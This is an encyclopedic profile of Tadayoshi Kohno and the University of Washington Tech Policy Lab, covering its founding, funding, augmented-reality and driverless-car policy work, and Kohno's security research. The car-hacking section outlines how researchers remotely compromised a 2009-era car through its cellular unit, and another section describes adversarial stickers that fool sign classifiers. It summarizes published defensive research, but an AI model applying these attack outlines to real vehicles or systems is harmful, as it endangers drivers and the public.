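# Tadayoshi Kohno and the University of Washington Tech Policy Lab

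## How the Lab was founded and how it works

The Tech Policy Lab at the University of Washington in Seattle is a small research group that studies new technologies and advises the people who make rules for them. Tadayoshi Kohno, a computer security researcher who also goes by Yoshi, founded it in 2013 with Ryan Calo, a law professor, and Batya Friedman, an information scientist. Faculty from their three fields still run it jointly. The Lab has since published on augmented reality, driverless cars, internet-connected toys, farming and artificial intelligence. Kohno taught at the university from 2006 to 2025 and is now a professor at Georgetown University. He did much of his best-known research with other groups, so it helps to note who wrote each work. It also helps to note who is reporting its effects, because most accounts of what the Lab has changed come from the Lab and its directors.

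### The three founders

Kohno came to policy questions through his work on a voting machine. In 2003, while he was a doctoral student at the University of California at San Diego and visiting Johns Hopkins University, the source code for a paperless touchscreen machine made by Diebold appeared online. Diebold's voting systems were then in use in 37 US states. Kohno, Stubblefield and colleagues (2004) examined the code in *Analysis of an Electronic Voting System* and found that a voter could program a smartcard at home and use it to vote repeatedly without detection. Poll workers could change votes and link them to the people who had cast them. The four researchers judged the machine unfit for a general election. They recommended machines that print a paper ballot for the voter to check, so that votes could be recounted without relying on the software. Their advice was for governments as much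 as for engineers, and Maryland and Ohio responded by hiring three firms to analyze the system independently. According to Kohno and colleagues, all three supported the findings, and one repeated the multiple-voting attack in a mock election. In 2008 Kohno and another group published what he describes as the first academic security analysis of a real wireless implantable medical device, which sits inside a patient's body and communicates by radio. Experiments on cars followed in 2010 and 2011.

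Calo works on law and emerging technology and publishes in technical venues as well as law reviews, according to Virginia Tech's *Ryan Calo* profile. Friedman is a pioneer of value sensitive design, which the Tech Policy Lab's *10 Years of Impact* (2025) defines as "a design process that engages human values at every stage". A team designing technology this way asks whose interests a product affects and where those interests conflict, and keeps asking while the product can still change. Roughly, researchers in Kohno's field could show what an attacker can make a system do, those in Calo's could show which laws apply and what they don't cover, and those in Friedman's could ask who gains or loses from the design.

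### The launch and the Microsoft gift

The Tech Policy Lab (2013) announced its opening on September 13, 2013, the day after a ceremony on campus. The university's School of Law, Information School, and Computer Science and Engineering unit took part. Microsoft provided a founding gift of $1.7 million. At the ceremony, the university's president, Michael Young, shared the stage with Microsoft's general counsel, Brad Smith, and its head of research, Peter Lee. The three founders gave a talk on innovation in technology policy.

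The Lab's first list of topics included online privacy, piracy, big data, public records and wearable technology, and the announcement also mentioned cybersecurity and censorship. The founders promised publications, training sessions and tools to help policymakers understand how a rule would affect the technology and help technologists understand how their design choices relate to existing policy.

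Friedman and Kohno gave different reasons why such a place was needed. Friedman said that technology "shoots ahead often leaving a huge policy vacuum", that policymakers then run to catch up, and that the challenge was to get technology and policy to develop together. Kohno said that computer scientists often look only at technology, legal scholars only at policy and social scientists only at social issues, and that they very rarely work in the same lab. Bringing these disciplines together does not by itself ensure that policy keeps up with technology.

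The Lab deals with the disciplines through its structure and with the timing through a rule about what to study. Under that rule, set out in the Tech Policy Lab's *Looking Back Moving Forward* (2019), it looks for technologies that are about to be adopted, could have large effects on society, or have too little research or money behind them.

Sources differ on the founders' titles. Microsoft (2013) called Calo the Lab's first director and Kohno and Friedman associate directors, with the leadership to rotate among them. The University of Washington's computer science department called all three co-directors in *UW Tech Policy Lab launched* (2013), and the Lab's own record of the launch (Tech Policy Lab, 2013) lists three founding directors. Kohno dates his co-directorship from 2014. The rotation that Microsoft described might explain the discrepancy, but that is a guess. The September 2013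 announcements agree, however, that Kohno helped found the Lab.

Kohno also kept his existing group, the university's Security and Privacy Research Lab, which he had co-directed since 2006. In *Launching the Companion “Tech Policy Lab”* (2013), that group presented the new lab as its companion. The two have shared people and projects since then, which is one reason readers credit the Tech Policy Lab with security research it did not do alone.

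### Who pays

Microsoft paid to start the Lab, which would advise lawmakers about technology, and the company had a stake in the issues involved. Its announcement opened with the policy implications of big data and of a cloud that moves data across borders, and Microsoft sold cloud services. It had also given millions of dollars to the university's computer science department since 2000.

On the first day, the founders said that any corporate money would come as an unrestricted gift, meaning money given without a contract or any promised result. The news site Xconomy reported this in its *Roundup*, putting the phrase "no-strings" in quotation marks. The Tech Policy Lab now applies the rule to all private donors. The Lab also says that faculty interest alone drives its research, and that government and foundation grants follow protocols meant to keep the work neutral.

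This helps prevent a sponsor from paying for a particular finding or blocking an unwelcome one. It does less to prevent subtler influence, since a research group that hopes for another gift may avoid subjects that would embarrass the donor, even if no contract requires it. The same concern applies to any university group with a corporate founder, and it is not evidence that Microsoft shaped anything the Lab published. Having many donors reduces this risk. The Lab's list of supporters includes the City of Seattle, the National Science Foundation and the Hewlett, Knight and MacArthur foundations, but it does not give amounts, so it is unclear how much the Lab has depended on any one of them.

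### How the work gets done

Three equal co-directors, one from each founding school, lead the Lab. They set the research and teaching agenda in consultation with faculty associates, professors who bring other specialties. The Lab had seven associates in 2019, including a linguist, an electrical engineer and an urban planner. Project teams of faculty, staff and students work under the directors and associates. The Lab had 17 students in the year before its 2019 report and more than 55 over its first five years, from a dozen or more departments.

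The Tech Policy Lab's *Annual Report* (2017) describes how a team of specialists in law, computer security and human-robot interaction studied "toys that listen", dolls and gadgets that record children and connect to the internet. The team interviewed parents and children who were trying out toys already on sale. They asked what the children thought the toys could understand and what worried the parents about privacy, then turned the answers into recommendations for toy designers and policymakers. Kohno is not among the six authors listed for the paper in the Tech Policy Lab's *Celebrating 10 Years* (2025).

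The Lab's guiding rule is "small is beautiful". It takes on few projects, keeps its directors close to all of them, and tries to act while a question is still open. In 2019 it listed three staff members, two of them researchers. By its own count, the Lab produced more than 20 academic papers in its first five years, along with two white papers, short reports that explain a technology and its legal and policy issues to policymakers. A group this small has to leave most of technology policy to others, so the directors' choice of subjects matters a good deal. The Lab developed a step-by-step method for studying the subjects they pick and a process, called Diverse Voices, for getting comments on drafts from under-represented groups.

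Students who are not on a project can come to the weekly discussions of topics in the news, such as the *Google v. Oracle* copyright case, consumer genetic testing or the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook data. Computer science students might explain how a security flaw works, and law students how the law applies to it. The meetings have continued for years. The World Affairs Council's profile *Alex Bolton* describes Bolton, the Lab's executive director, hosting them for law, doctoral, medical and undergraduate students.

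Through a service called Tech to Policy, law students answer narrower questions about law or policy from students and faculty working on privacy and security. A researcher planning to break into a commercial device to test it, for example, needs to know beforehand whether the test might be illegal. The law students also get practice on technical problems that have not yet reached a court.

It is harder to establish whether mixing disciplines produces better policy than whether it produces people who can talk to each other. Gennie Gebhart, a former student who went on to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told the Tech Policy Lab that learning to hold conversations across disciplines had been "incredible preparation" for the job. The Lab chose that quotation for its own anniversary report, however, and a student who got little out of the Lab would be unlikely to appear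 there.

### The Security Cards

A deck of cards from the year of the launch combines Kohno's and Friedman's approaches. The cards help with threat modelling, which means working out in advance who might attack a system, why, how and with what harm. Kohno had done a version of this for the voting machine. The 2004 paper includes a chart that matches eleven attacks, such as voting more than once or linking voters to their votes, with the people who could carry them out. Those people include a voter with a forged smartcard, a poll worker, an internet provider and the programmers who wrote the software.

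Experts can draw up such a chart because they already know what to look for, but beginners tend to need prompting. *The Security Cards* (Denning, Friedman and Kohno, 2013) is a deck of cards that provides prompts in four dimensions, three about the attacker and one about the people who get hurt.

| Dimension | Question for the group | Some of the cards |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary's Motivations | Who would attack this, and why? | Money; Malice or Revenge; Desire or Obsession; Politics |
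| Adversary's Resources | What does the attacker have to work with? | Expertise; Time; Inside Knowledge; Impunity |
| Adversary's Methods | How would the attack go? | Technological Attack; Manipulation or Coercion; Attack Cover-Up |
| Human Impact | What could people lose? | Financial Wellbeing; Emotional Wellbeing; Relationships; The Biosphere |

There are 42 cards. Denning and colleagues explain that each has a title and a photograph on one side, and an introduction to the theme with some examples on the other. The Expertise card, in the University of Washington's *Adversary's Resources* (2013) dimension, gives the examples of a novice at breaking into networks, an expert lock-picker and a skilled con artist, which shows that an attacker may not need to be good with computers. In the suggested exercise, three to five people choose a system and look through the deck. They rank the cards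 within each dimension by relevance and risk, then explain the ranking. By the end, they may have begun to identify particular attackers and attacks.

As an invented example, suppose a company is designing a front-door lock that opens from a phone. Most groups would think of a burglar first. The motive is Money, the resource is Expertise, the method is a Technological Attack on the lock's radio signal, and the harm falls under Financial Wellbeing. Stronger encryption is the natural defense. Then someone draws the Desire or Obsession card and thinks of a former partner. This attacker has Inside Knowledge, perhaps an old password, and may use Manipulation or Coercion to get a new one from the company's help desk. Even if nothing is stolen, the resident is afraid. That harm belongs under Emotional Wellbeing, a card in the University of Washington's *Human Impact* (2013) suit that covers effects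 on people's peace of mind. Encryption doesn't stop someone who logs in with a working password, so the resident needs a simple way to cancel everyone else's access and a help desk that checks who is calling.

The fourth dimension shows Friedman's influence most clearly. A security review that starts from the machine will find ways to break it, but can miss the second attacker entirely because the lock is working as intended. Asking what people stand to lose brings that attacker into the review. The cards do not show how likely either attack is, and the ranking is only as good as the judgment of the people doing it. The Tech Policy Lab reports that the cards have been praised as a teaching tool and as a guide for professionals, but it does not identify who praised them.

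The Lab also lists the cards as one of its 2013 publications, but the cards credit Kohno's Security and Privacy Research Lab and Friedman's Value Sensitive Design Research Lab. Tamara Denning, the third author, was Kohno's doctoral student at the time, and her dissertation, *Human-Centric Security and Privacy for Emerging Technologies* (2014), names Friedman as a member of its reading committee. So the deck is better described as a joint product of two older groups, which the Lab then used in its own projects. None of the deck's authors is a lawyer, but the Lab's work on augmented reality combined Calo's field, law, with Kohno's and Friedman's.

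## The 2015 primer on augmented reality

Augmented reality (AR) is technology that senses the user's surroundings and, in real time, adds information to what the user perceives. A simple example is a phone app that translates a street sign when the user points the camera at it. Glasses that put a name beside each face in a room would be a more troubling example. *Augmented Reality* (2015), a primer for policymakers, was the UW Tech Policy Lab's first white paper. When it came out, Google and Microsoft had shown headsets, but few people owned one.

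### The research behind it

Kohno had studied the security of AR before the Lab existed. Roesner, Kohno and Molnar examined the risks of the systems themselves in *Security and Privacy for Augmented Reality Systems* (2014), which they submitted ten months before the Lab opened. Kohno also worked on a project about people who had not chosen to use the technology.

Denning, Dehlawi and Kohno (2014), in *In Situ with Bystanders of Augmented Reality Glasses*, reported on 12 visits to Seattle cafés in the spring and summer of 2013. One researcher sat down to work wearing video glasses with a dummy camera attached. The other then interviewed customers, asking whether they had noticed the glasses, how recording with them compared with recording on a phone, and whether they would want to be asked first.

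Of the 31 people interviewed, 16 were indifferent to being around such a device, 12 reacted negatively and one reacted positively. Eleven had not particularly noticed the glasses, even though the researchers favored people who seemed to have seen them. Sixteen mentioned how discreet the recording could be. A dance student wondered how anyone would know the glasses were on: "Does it blink?" A woman who worked in social services worried that abusive former partners could use footage to find their victims. Seventeen people wanted the wearer to ask permission, and 12 were interested in a device that would block recording.

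These were café customers in a city full of technology companies, and the researchers treated the counts as rough. They were more interested in what a designer could do about the objections. They wrote that a light could warn bystanders, but that malware could bypass it and some manufacturers might not comply. A physical shutter over the camera was another option.

Roesner, Denning and colleagues (2014), in *Augmented Reality*, added legal analysis. All five authors, including Kohno and Calo, listed the Lab as an affiliation. Their short workshop paper contains much of the primer's framework, including its list of AR's features and its division of legal problems into those of input and those of output. The primer added a separate discussion of how AR would affect different groups of people.

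### The four-step method

The primer follows the Lab's step-by-step method. Researchers define the technology with help from technologists, then use the social sciences and humanities to think through its effects on different people. They work with legal scholars to look for assumptions in the law that no longer hold. Finally, they offer conditional recommendations of the form "if you value this, then do that", which leave the choice of values to the policymaker.

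For the definition, the Lab listed six features. Most AR systems have most of them.

| Feature | Example |
|---|---|
| Senses the real world | A camera or microphone worn on the body |
| Processes data in real time | Translating a sign while the user looks at it |
| Outputs information to the user, generally overlaid on normal perception | Text on a lens, a voice or a vibration |
| Provides contextual information | Ratings for a restaurant the user is passing |
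| Recognizes and tracks real objects or people | A name label that follows a face |
| Is mobile or wearable | Glasses, a phone or a windshield display |

The second step showed that AR could help and harm the same group. Young people in prison could use it to practice manual work that would otherwise require expensive equipment. After their release, it could also show their arrest records to landlords and employers.

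For the third step, the Lab sorted the legal issues, all in US law, into collection (what a device records) and display (what it shows). One collection problem is that US courts recognize a weaker claim to privacy in information that people willingly give to a company, such as bank records. Glasses that send video to a company's servers for processing could give the company a record of nearly everything the wearer does, and the same rule could apply to that record. As Roesner and colleagues pointed out, a designer's choice between storing data on the device and in the cloud also affects the wearer's legal protection.

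Another collection problem involves the constitutional right to record police officers and other public officials, which some federal courts had begun to recognize and which people may want to keep. This right is fairly manageable when someone points a camera at an officer. But glasses that record continuously will also capture private conversations nearby, and a right broad enough to cover the whole recording would leave bystanders with little privacy.

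On the display side, an employer's glasses might show a job applicant's arrest record where the law forbids employers to consider it. The information may be true, and the employer may not have asked for it, but it could still influence the decision. In the other example, a reader eats a poisonous mushroom because a guidebook was wrong. The publisher is not liable, because US law generally does not treat information as a product. An AR app that labels the mushroom in the user's hand as safe is harder to classify. The Lab thought such cases could lead to a new category of product liability.

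The primer ends with five recommendations:

- Build systems that can be updated, and write laws that do not assume AR will stay as it is.
- Conduct threat modelling.
- Coordinate with designers, so that they know what policymakers value and policymakers understand the technology.
- Consult people with different characteristics, experiences and abilities.
- Acknowledge tradeoffs, such as faster processing in the cloud at some cost to privacy.

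Only the last of these is strictly conditional, since whether a policymaker wants glasses that run anyone's apps might depend on whether they care most about innovation or safety. The other four are general good practice. The Lab called them conditional because they do not promote a particular vision of AR. This makes them easy for people with opposing views to accept, but it also leaves disputes unsettled, such as whether glasses should be able to identify strangers.

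The security researchers' influence is clearest in the primer's advice on threat modelling. The Lab told policymakers to consider who might attack an AR system and how, without assuming that "no one would ever do that". Kohno, Denning and Friedman had built the Security Cards for the same purpose. Threat modelling matters more for AR than for most software because an attack could injure someone. The primer's example of negligence is an advertisement that covers a stop sign on a car's windshield display. A security researcher would also ask who might cover the sign on purpose.

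Kohno is one of nine contributors, who are listed alphabetically, and the text does not attribute passages to individuals. The UW Information School's *Life, enhanced* describes Calo as lead author "together with" Friedman, Kohno and Roesner. *Security Lab members co-author policy primer on augmented reality*, from Kohno's own group, the UW Security Lab, counts Kohno, Roesner and Denning "among the lead authors". It is reasonable to connect the threat modelling advice with those three, but not to credit Kohno with writing it.

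### Diverse Voices

Before publishing the primer, the Lab tried out Diverse Voices on the draft. The UW Tech Policy Lab's *Developing Inclusive Tech Policy* dates the method to 2015. Lassana Magassa, a doctoral student who organized the AR panels, later wrote the how-to guide with Meg Young and Friedman. The method works like this:

1. Facilitators choose a polished draft whose authors are willing to change it.
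2. They list the groups that the technology could affect, including people who would never use it, and choose at least three. They favor groups that could be badly affected and have little say in policy.
3. For each group they recruit at least three experiential experts, people who know the group's situation from living it or from close association with its members. At least one must have lived it. Panelists receive the draft two weeks ahead.
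4. Each panel meets separately for 90 minutes. Facilitators introduce the technology with videos and cartoons, then spend about an hour on the draft, asking, for example, what mistakes its wording could lead policymakers to make.
5. The facilitators group the comments into themes and send the authors a memo that links each point to passages in the draft.
6. The authors revise the document, and the panelists see the new version.

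A panel takes two facilitators about 40 hours each, mostly to recruit panelists and analyze what they say. The panelists on augmented reality each spent about six hours, unpaid.

The Lab held three panels on AR, one each with people with disabilities, women, and people who had been in prison or worked with prisoners. The draft primer defined AR as something that overlays information on the user's usual perception. The disability panel, which included a blind developer of assistive technology, objected. For a blind person, glasses that describe obstacles aloud partly replace sight rather than add to it. The Lab changed the primer's summary definition to say that AR works "by supplementing or replacing human senses".

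A company can ban AR from the boardroom without much harm to a user for whom it is an extra, but a user who needs it to replace a sense may be able to claim it as assistive technology under laws such as the Americans with Disabilities Act. The panel's point also complicates a privacy measure that Roesner and colleagues had discussed, in which a place such as a movie theater could signal nearby devices to stop sensing. One panelist imagined glasses that shut off automatically in a bathroom while a person with low vision was using them to get around.

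The revision was incomplete, since the third feature on the primer's list still describes an overlay on "the user's usual perception". But the new wording spread. Hobson's *Reality Check*, a study of AR regulation for the think tank R Street, quoted the definition with "replacing" in it.

The other panels changed the examples. The draft had warned that AR could make people in public feel watched. The women's panel replied that hands-free directions could make women feel safer than staring at a phone, and that a discreet camera could document abuse. The panel on prison suggested using AR for education there. Calo said this example replaced a planned one about teaching Stanford quarterbacks to pick receivers.

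All three panels missed a problem that became obvious in July 2016, when the phone game *Pokémon GO* sent players outdoors to find digital creatures. Many young men of color were uncomfortable wandering through unfamiliar places, perhaps at night, while pointing a phone around. Calo concluded that the Lab might need a panel on race every time.

The Lab's second trial went differently. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, had drafted a paper on how governments could promote automated driving. The Lab held panels of young people, people who did not drive, and people with extremely low incomes, and paid each panelist $150. The low-income panel called the proposals punitive because higher fuel taxes, stricter enforcement and higher insurance minimums would fall on people who could not afford a newer car. A mother of two small children said she could not manage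 a grocery trip by bus and would drive unregistered and uninsured if she had to. Smith accepted much of the criticism but thought driving was still too cheap, and left the paper unchanged. He also considered some comments outside its scope, such as those about whether automated vehicles were a good idea at all.

The Tech Policy Lab published both cases in a 2019 journal article. They show that a few people can find serious problems in a draft but cannot make an author act on them. The AR case is a rather easy test of whether an author will act, because the one who did was a director of the Lab that ran the panels. Washington State's court system was a better test. It wanted help revising its principles for using technology, and after hearing from panelists including immigrants, rural residents and formerly incarcerated people, the revisers added principles on language access and keeping a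 human touch. Panels of three to six people still can't represent a whole group, and the facilitators decide which groups to hear.

### The Senate hearing

In November 2016 the Senate Commerce Committee held what it called the first congressional hearing on augmented reality (*Commerce to Convene First Congressional Hearing on Augmented Reality*, 2016). Calo testified, but Kohno did not. The Lab has since written that its primer "formed the basis" of the hearing and entered the congressional record.

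The official transcript, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Exploring Augmented Reality* (2017), confirms that the primer entered the record. Calo went through the five recommendations aloud and attached the primer to the written testimony, and the committee reprinted it. Nothing in the transcript shows that the primer led to the hearing, though committee staff may have used it to prepare. The chairman, John Thune, opened with *Pokémon GO*, did not mention the primer, and warned against regulating too soon. The other four witnesses were a market analyst, the heads of two AR companies and a lawyer for the video game industry.

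Senator Bill Nelson asked whether a hacker could make a flock of birds appear in front of a pilot who was using AR. Calo answered by citing Kohno's research on taking over cars and explaining threat modelling. Calo also said that Kohno, while using a running app, had seen what looked like a spider on the phone, thrown the phone to the ground and broken it. The spider was an exterminator's advertisement. Calo compared the trick to a "digital assault", a term from the 2014 workshop paper, which had used the same kind of advertisement as an example without mentioning Kohno.

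### Smart glasses in 2025 and 2026

The market the Lab was preparing for now exists. Meta's manufacturing partner reported selling more than 7 million pairs of its smart glasses in 2025, according to *Your Glasses Shouldn’t Be Able to Dox Me* (Collins, 2026). Some smart glasses have no display, but the primer's definition of augmented reality also covers output through a speaker.

Covert recording is no longer hypothetical. Meta's glasses have a light that is supposed to warn bystanders of recording. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Smart glasses privacy reckoning* that Meta was making the light harder to tamper with while also testing glasses with always-on sensing. Two months later, Kimery (2026) reported in *Meta’s smart glasses privacy defense falters when AI can use camera* that the glasses' AI could analyze the surroundings through the camera without turning the light on. The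 café study had anticipated tampering and malware, but here bystanders get no warning even when the glasses work as designed.

Face recognition, one of the primer's examples, is also now real. In 2024 two Harvard students combined Meta's glasses with a face search engine and public databases. Collins describes how they identified strangers and found their home addresses, and in several cases confirmed the details by talking to them. In June 2026 Quintin and Alajaji wrote in *VICTORY* that Meta had removed face recognition code from the glasses' companion app days after *WIRED* revealed it. Meta had called the dormant feature "purely exploratory", according to SmarterArticles' *Meta Built Face Recognition for Smart Glasses* (2026). The feature falls into both of the primer's categories, because the glasses would collect a bystander's face to display a name to the wearer.

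Much of the response has been to restrict smart glasses in particular places and investigate particular products. New York banned them from all 1,240 of its courts, and *Australia, Europe and US move to restrict smart glasses over privacy concerns* (Kimery, 2026) describes further bans and investigations on three continents. A courthouse ban is close to what worried the disability panel, since a blind visitor may need the glasses to find the right room.

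People disagree on whether the glasses need their own laws. Ambrose (2026), in *How Existing Laws Can Address Surveillance Fears About Smart Glasses*, argued for punishing misuse under current US law and passing a general federal privacy law, rather than restricting one kind of device. Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain have asked for a common EU position, citing face recognition and weak protection for bystanders. Soares (2026), in *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage*, reported that Henna Virkkunen, a European Commission vice-president, considered the existing rules adequate. Virkkunen added that the benefits for people with disabilities did not exempt the glasses from EU law. Meanwhile, EU governments are backing changes to data protection law that could make it easier for companies to train AI on what the glasses record, partly by removing people's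 unconditional right to object.

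## Driverless cars: the 2017 city report and Kohno's security research

After its work on augmented reality, the Tech Policy Lab wrote *Driverless Seattle*, a guide to driverless cars for its own city, published in February 2017. The report lists eight contributors, including Calo but not Kohno, whose only evident connection to it is that he was a director of the Lab. Kohno's own research on cars is about attackers, a subject the report covers only briefly.

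### The advice to Seattle

The report is about automated vehicles, which do some or all of the driving. The contributors considered "self-driving car" too vague a term for policy because it covers very different machines. They recommended six levels from the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE), an industry standards body. At Level 0, a person does all the driving. A Level 1 system can help with either steering or speed, and a Level 2 system can handle both, but the driver still has to watch the road. A Level 3 system monitors the road in some conditions, such as on a freeway, and the driver must be ready to take over when it signals. At Level 4, nobody needs to be ready to take over as long as the car stays within those conditions. A Level 5 vehicle can drive itself everywhere. The level matters for policy because drunk driving laws, for example, make sense at Level 2 but much less so for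 a passenger at Level 5.

The contributors wanted Seattle to choose a general approach first, so that its later decisions would be consistent. The city could promote itself as a center for the industry, avoid interfering with companies, as Pittsburgh had done, or set strict limits until other places had proved the technology. Like the augmented reality primer, the report leaves that choice to the policymaker. It then covers six challenges.

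| Challenge | Main recommendation |
|---|---|
| Traffic and transportation planning | Use data from the vehicles to manage traffic, update forecasts and explore shared ownership |
| Infrastructure | Plan for new communications, charging and curb space, and work with companies on standards |
| Revenue and budgeting | Replace lost fines and parking fees from several sources |
| Liability and insurance | Build relationships with vehicle companies and insurers, since the state regulates insurance |
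| Police and emergency services | Train officers for traffic stops and crashes involving automated vehicles |
| Social justice and equity | Consult disadvantaged groups at every stage, for example through Diverse Voices |

The contributors advised planning for a mix of human-driven and automated vehicles through at least 2050. Some benefits, such as smoother traffic, might not arrive until most vehicles were automated, while some drawbacks would start much sooner.

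Traffic fines, for example, brought in $29.2 million, or 2.6% of Seattle's main operating fund. Parking tickets had historically made up 70% to 85% of the fines, or roughly $20 million to $25 million. An empty automated car could avoid a ticket by driving off when its time ran out. If half the cars in Seattle did that and the rest kept getting tickets at the same rate, the city would lose $10 million to $12 million a year, about 1% of the fund.

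The city could probably absorb that. The harder problem is that if automated vehicles began as luxuries, the remaining fines would fall on people who couldn't afford one. The contributors also worried that agencies might make up the money unfairly, for instance by charging people to call 911. They considered registration fees, tolls and a tax on miles driven, found drawbacks in each, and advised Seattle not to rely on any one of them.

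Challenge Seattle, a group led by chief executives from the region, paid for the work through the university's new Mobility Innovation Center. The money was for research on a particular subject, which is a little hard to reconcile with the Lab's statement that faculty interest alone drives its research. Still, the report doesn't read like an advertisement for the industry, since it warns about congestion and inequality and discusses new taxes.

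The money supported graduate students in urban planning, law, business and communications. The absence of computer science may be why security gets so little space. The contributors mentioned cyberattacks twice, once as a risk to stored traffic data and once as a reason for new insurance products, but made no recommendation about them. They did suggest that Seattle look into a "kill switch" that would let police stop an automated vehicle, though other people might also gain access to it.

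In the University of Washington's 2017 press release *Driverless Seattle*, Scott Kubly, then director of Seattle's transportation department, called the report "a solid foundation for next steps." The Tech Policy Lab later said the report's main effect was to help policymakers understand the technology, and that it had also positioned the Lab as a leading expert. Neither statement shows that Seattle adopted any of the recommendations.

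### Automated vehicles since the report

No Level 4 vehicle was on the market in February 2017. BMW, Ford and Nissan expected to introduce them in the early 2020s, while more cautious forecasters expected them in the 2030s or 2040s. Level 4 vehicles first reached the public in fleets for hire. Waymo, which grew out of Google's driverless car project, opened a driverless ride service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and had expanded to several other US cities by 2025. In September 2025 it announced that it was bringing cars to Seattle, at first with human drivers.

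Someone who can't afford an automated car may be able to afford a ride in one, so the inequality between owners and everyone else could be smaller than the contributors feared. They also thought shared fleets were the model most likely to help with traffic, although a taxi driving around empty still takes up road space. Their advice to plan for a mix of automated and human-driven cars looks sound, since people still do most of the driving.

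According to GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, driverless vehicles were legal in Washington State in 2017 because no law prohibited them, and state law neither defined nor regulated them. That June, Governor Jay Inslee signed an executive order allowing companies to test vehicles with or without a person inside if they first certified to the state that they met the conditions. A 2020 law required companies testing vehicles to carry at least $5 million in insurance and report collisions. The contributors had warned Seattle that state and federal rules might limit what a city could do on its own.

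### Taking control of an ordinary car

Kohno's research on cars started before the Lab existed and involved human-driven cars. He led the work with Stefan Savage of the University of California at San Diego, according to *They were very unsure what to do with us* (2021), an account from the Allen School, the University of Washington's computer science department. In 2010 their team connected a computer to the internal network of a car that Fortune (2016) identified as a 2009 Chevrolet Impala.

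In a car of that kind, dozens of small computers control parts such as the brakes, engine and locks, and they exchange messages over shared wiring. The researchers found that anyone able to send messages on that wiring could apply or release individual brakes, whatever the driver did. Franziska Roesner, then a student on the team, told the Allen School that during the experiments they once accidentally left the horn stuck on outside the computer science building.

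Critics pointed out that an attacker who can get inside a car can simply cut the brake lines. Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues, in *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces* (2011), accepted that objection and looked for ways in that did not require touching the car. Kohno was one of the ten authors. They found several. An attacker could infect the device that mechanics plug into a car, hide an attack in a song on a CD, or use the car's Bluetooth connection. An attacker could also phone the car, whose emergency and navigation unit had its own cellular connection. That attack worked like this:

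1. A laptop called the car repeatedly. The unit sent each caller a challenge, but because of a flaw it accepted certain wrong answers about once in 256 tries. The researchers reported getting through after 128 calls on average.
2. The laptop changed the unit's time limit from 12 seconds to 60, which left enough time to send the attack.
3. It called again and sent more data than the unit had set aside memory for. The excess overwrote nearby memory and let the attackers run their own code.
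4. That code downloaded more software over the car's internet connection.

The driver got no warning. The team could also do it by calling the car from an office phone and playing a recording from an iPod into the mouthpiece.

After gaining access, the researchers tracked a car's location and recorded conversations inside it. They made two cars more than 1,000 miles apart chime in response to a single command. In a staged theft, their software unlocked the doors and started the engine, and an accomplice drove the car forward and backward. They stopped there because they did not want to break the steering lock.

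The study covered one moderately priced model, and the team did not test whether the same attacks would work on others. They knew of no real attacks and called the idea of terrorists disabling brakes across a whole fleet highly speculative. They thought theft and eavesdropping were more plausible.

Their explanation for the flaws is probably the most useful part of the paper for a policymaker. Nearly all the flaws were at points where one company's software interacted with another's. Carmakers bought software the way they bought mechanical parts, by giving a supplier a specification and receiving the finished component. They often could not see the source code, so they had trouble checking whether the pieces worked together safely. The researchers proposed ordinary fixes. For example, a car should not accept a new Bluetooth device unless the driver asks it to, and an incoming call should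 only wake the car, which would then dial out itself.

General Motors took five years to issue a fix for its millions of vehicles with the vulnerable system, according to the UW computer science department's summary of a *Wired* article (UW CSE, 2015). In July 2015, two other researchers took control of a Jeep over the internet, and Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles within days. *Five Years On, Car Hacking Research Still Triggering Alarms* (UC San Diego, 2015) describes this as the first recall by any carmaker to fix a cybersecurity problem. Kohno told the Associated Press at the time that an "adversary only needs to find one way to compromise the system". The Jeep researchers had named the car and let a journalist drive it during the attack, whereas the 2011 paper does not name its model. This publicity may explain why Fiat Chrysler acted faster than General Motors.

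The earlier work also had effects, though most accounts of them come from the researchers and their universities. Oberlin College writes in *Computer Science Professor Stephen Checkoway Receives Golden Goose Award* that the work led to the SAE's first cybersecurity standards and that these were "quickly issued", but the SAE's guidebook on the subject did not appear until 2016. In 2012 DARPA, the US military's research agency, started a program to build vehicles and other machines that resist hacking. Kohno puts its budget at $70 million and writes that others have cited the car research as the impetus.

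In 2021 the American Association for the Advancement of Science gave Kohno, Savage, Stephen Checkoway and Karl Koscher its Golden Goose Award, which honors research that may have looked obscure or funny but turned out to matter. The Tech Policy Lab lists the prize among its awards as an honor for a co-director, though both studies were finished at least two years before the Lab opened.

### Stickers on a stop sign

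The 2011 attacks relied on mistakes in a car's software. Kohno's next well-known work on driving involved fooling a system without breaking into it. An adversarial example is an input, such as an altered road sign, designed to make a machine-learning system misread it. In 2013 other researchers had shown that changing a few pixels could make an image-recognition model give the wrong answer. This method required changing the digital image, but an attacker on a street corner can change only the object in front of the camera.

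Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, including Kohno, tried this in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, which they posted in 2017 and presented at a computer vision conference in 2018. They used a classifier, a program that sorts pictures into a fixed set of categories, in this case types of road sign. Because they knew exactly how it worked, they could calculate which changes to a stop sign would push the classifier toward a wrong answer.

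A pattern that works in one photograph can fail when the car moves, so the team searched for one that worked across many pictures of the sign, taken at different distances and angles and in different light. They limited the changes to a few patches they could print as black and white stickers. To a person, the result looked like a vandalized stop sign.

In the stationary tests, the classifier classified the sign as a 45-mile-per-hour speed limit in every photograph. In video from a moving car, it did so in 84.8% of the frames that the team checked. However, the researchers had trained this classifier themselves, and it received pictures already cropped to the sign. No car ran through an intersection in these tests, and a real vehicle has to find the sign first and may have other ways of detecting that it should stop.

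The team addressed part of this in a second paper in 2018, on object detectors, which both locate and label things in a scene. Outdoors, a common detector missed a stickered stop sign in 63.5% of video frames. Wang, Xie and colleagues later tested published attacks on commercial cars. Their 2025 paper, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, reported that some attacks worked every time against particular functions in particular cars, but that success rates overall were much lower than earlier papers suggested. One likely reason is that many commercial systems keep a sign in memory once they have recognized it, so an attacker trying to hide a sign has to prevent recognition from the moment it comes into view.

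The stop sign became well known anyway, and the Science Museum in London displayed it in a 2019 exhibition on driverless vehicles. Kohno writes that the paper has been cited as part of the motivation for another $70 million DARPA program, on defending machine learning against deception. The Tech Policy Lab lists both stop-sign papers among its publications. Kohno, Ivan Evtimov and Earlence Fernandes all had ties to the Lab, but researchers at other universities shared the work, including the first author, Kevin Eykholt, who was at the University of Michigan.

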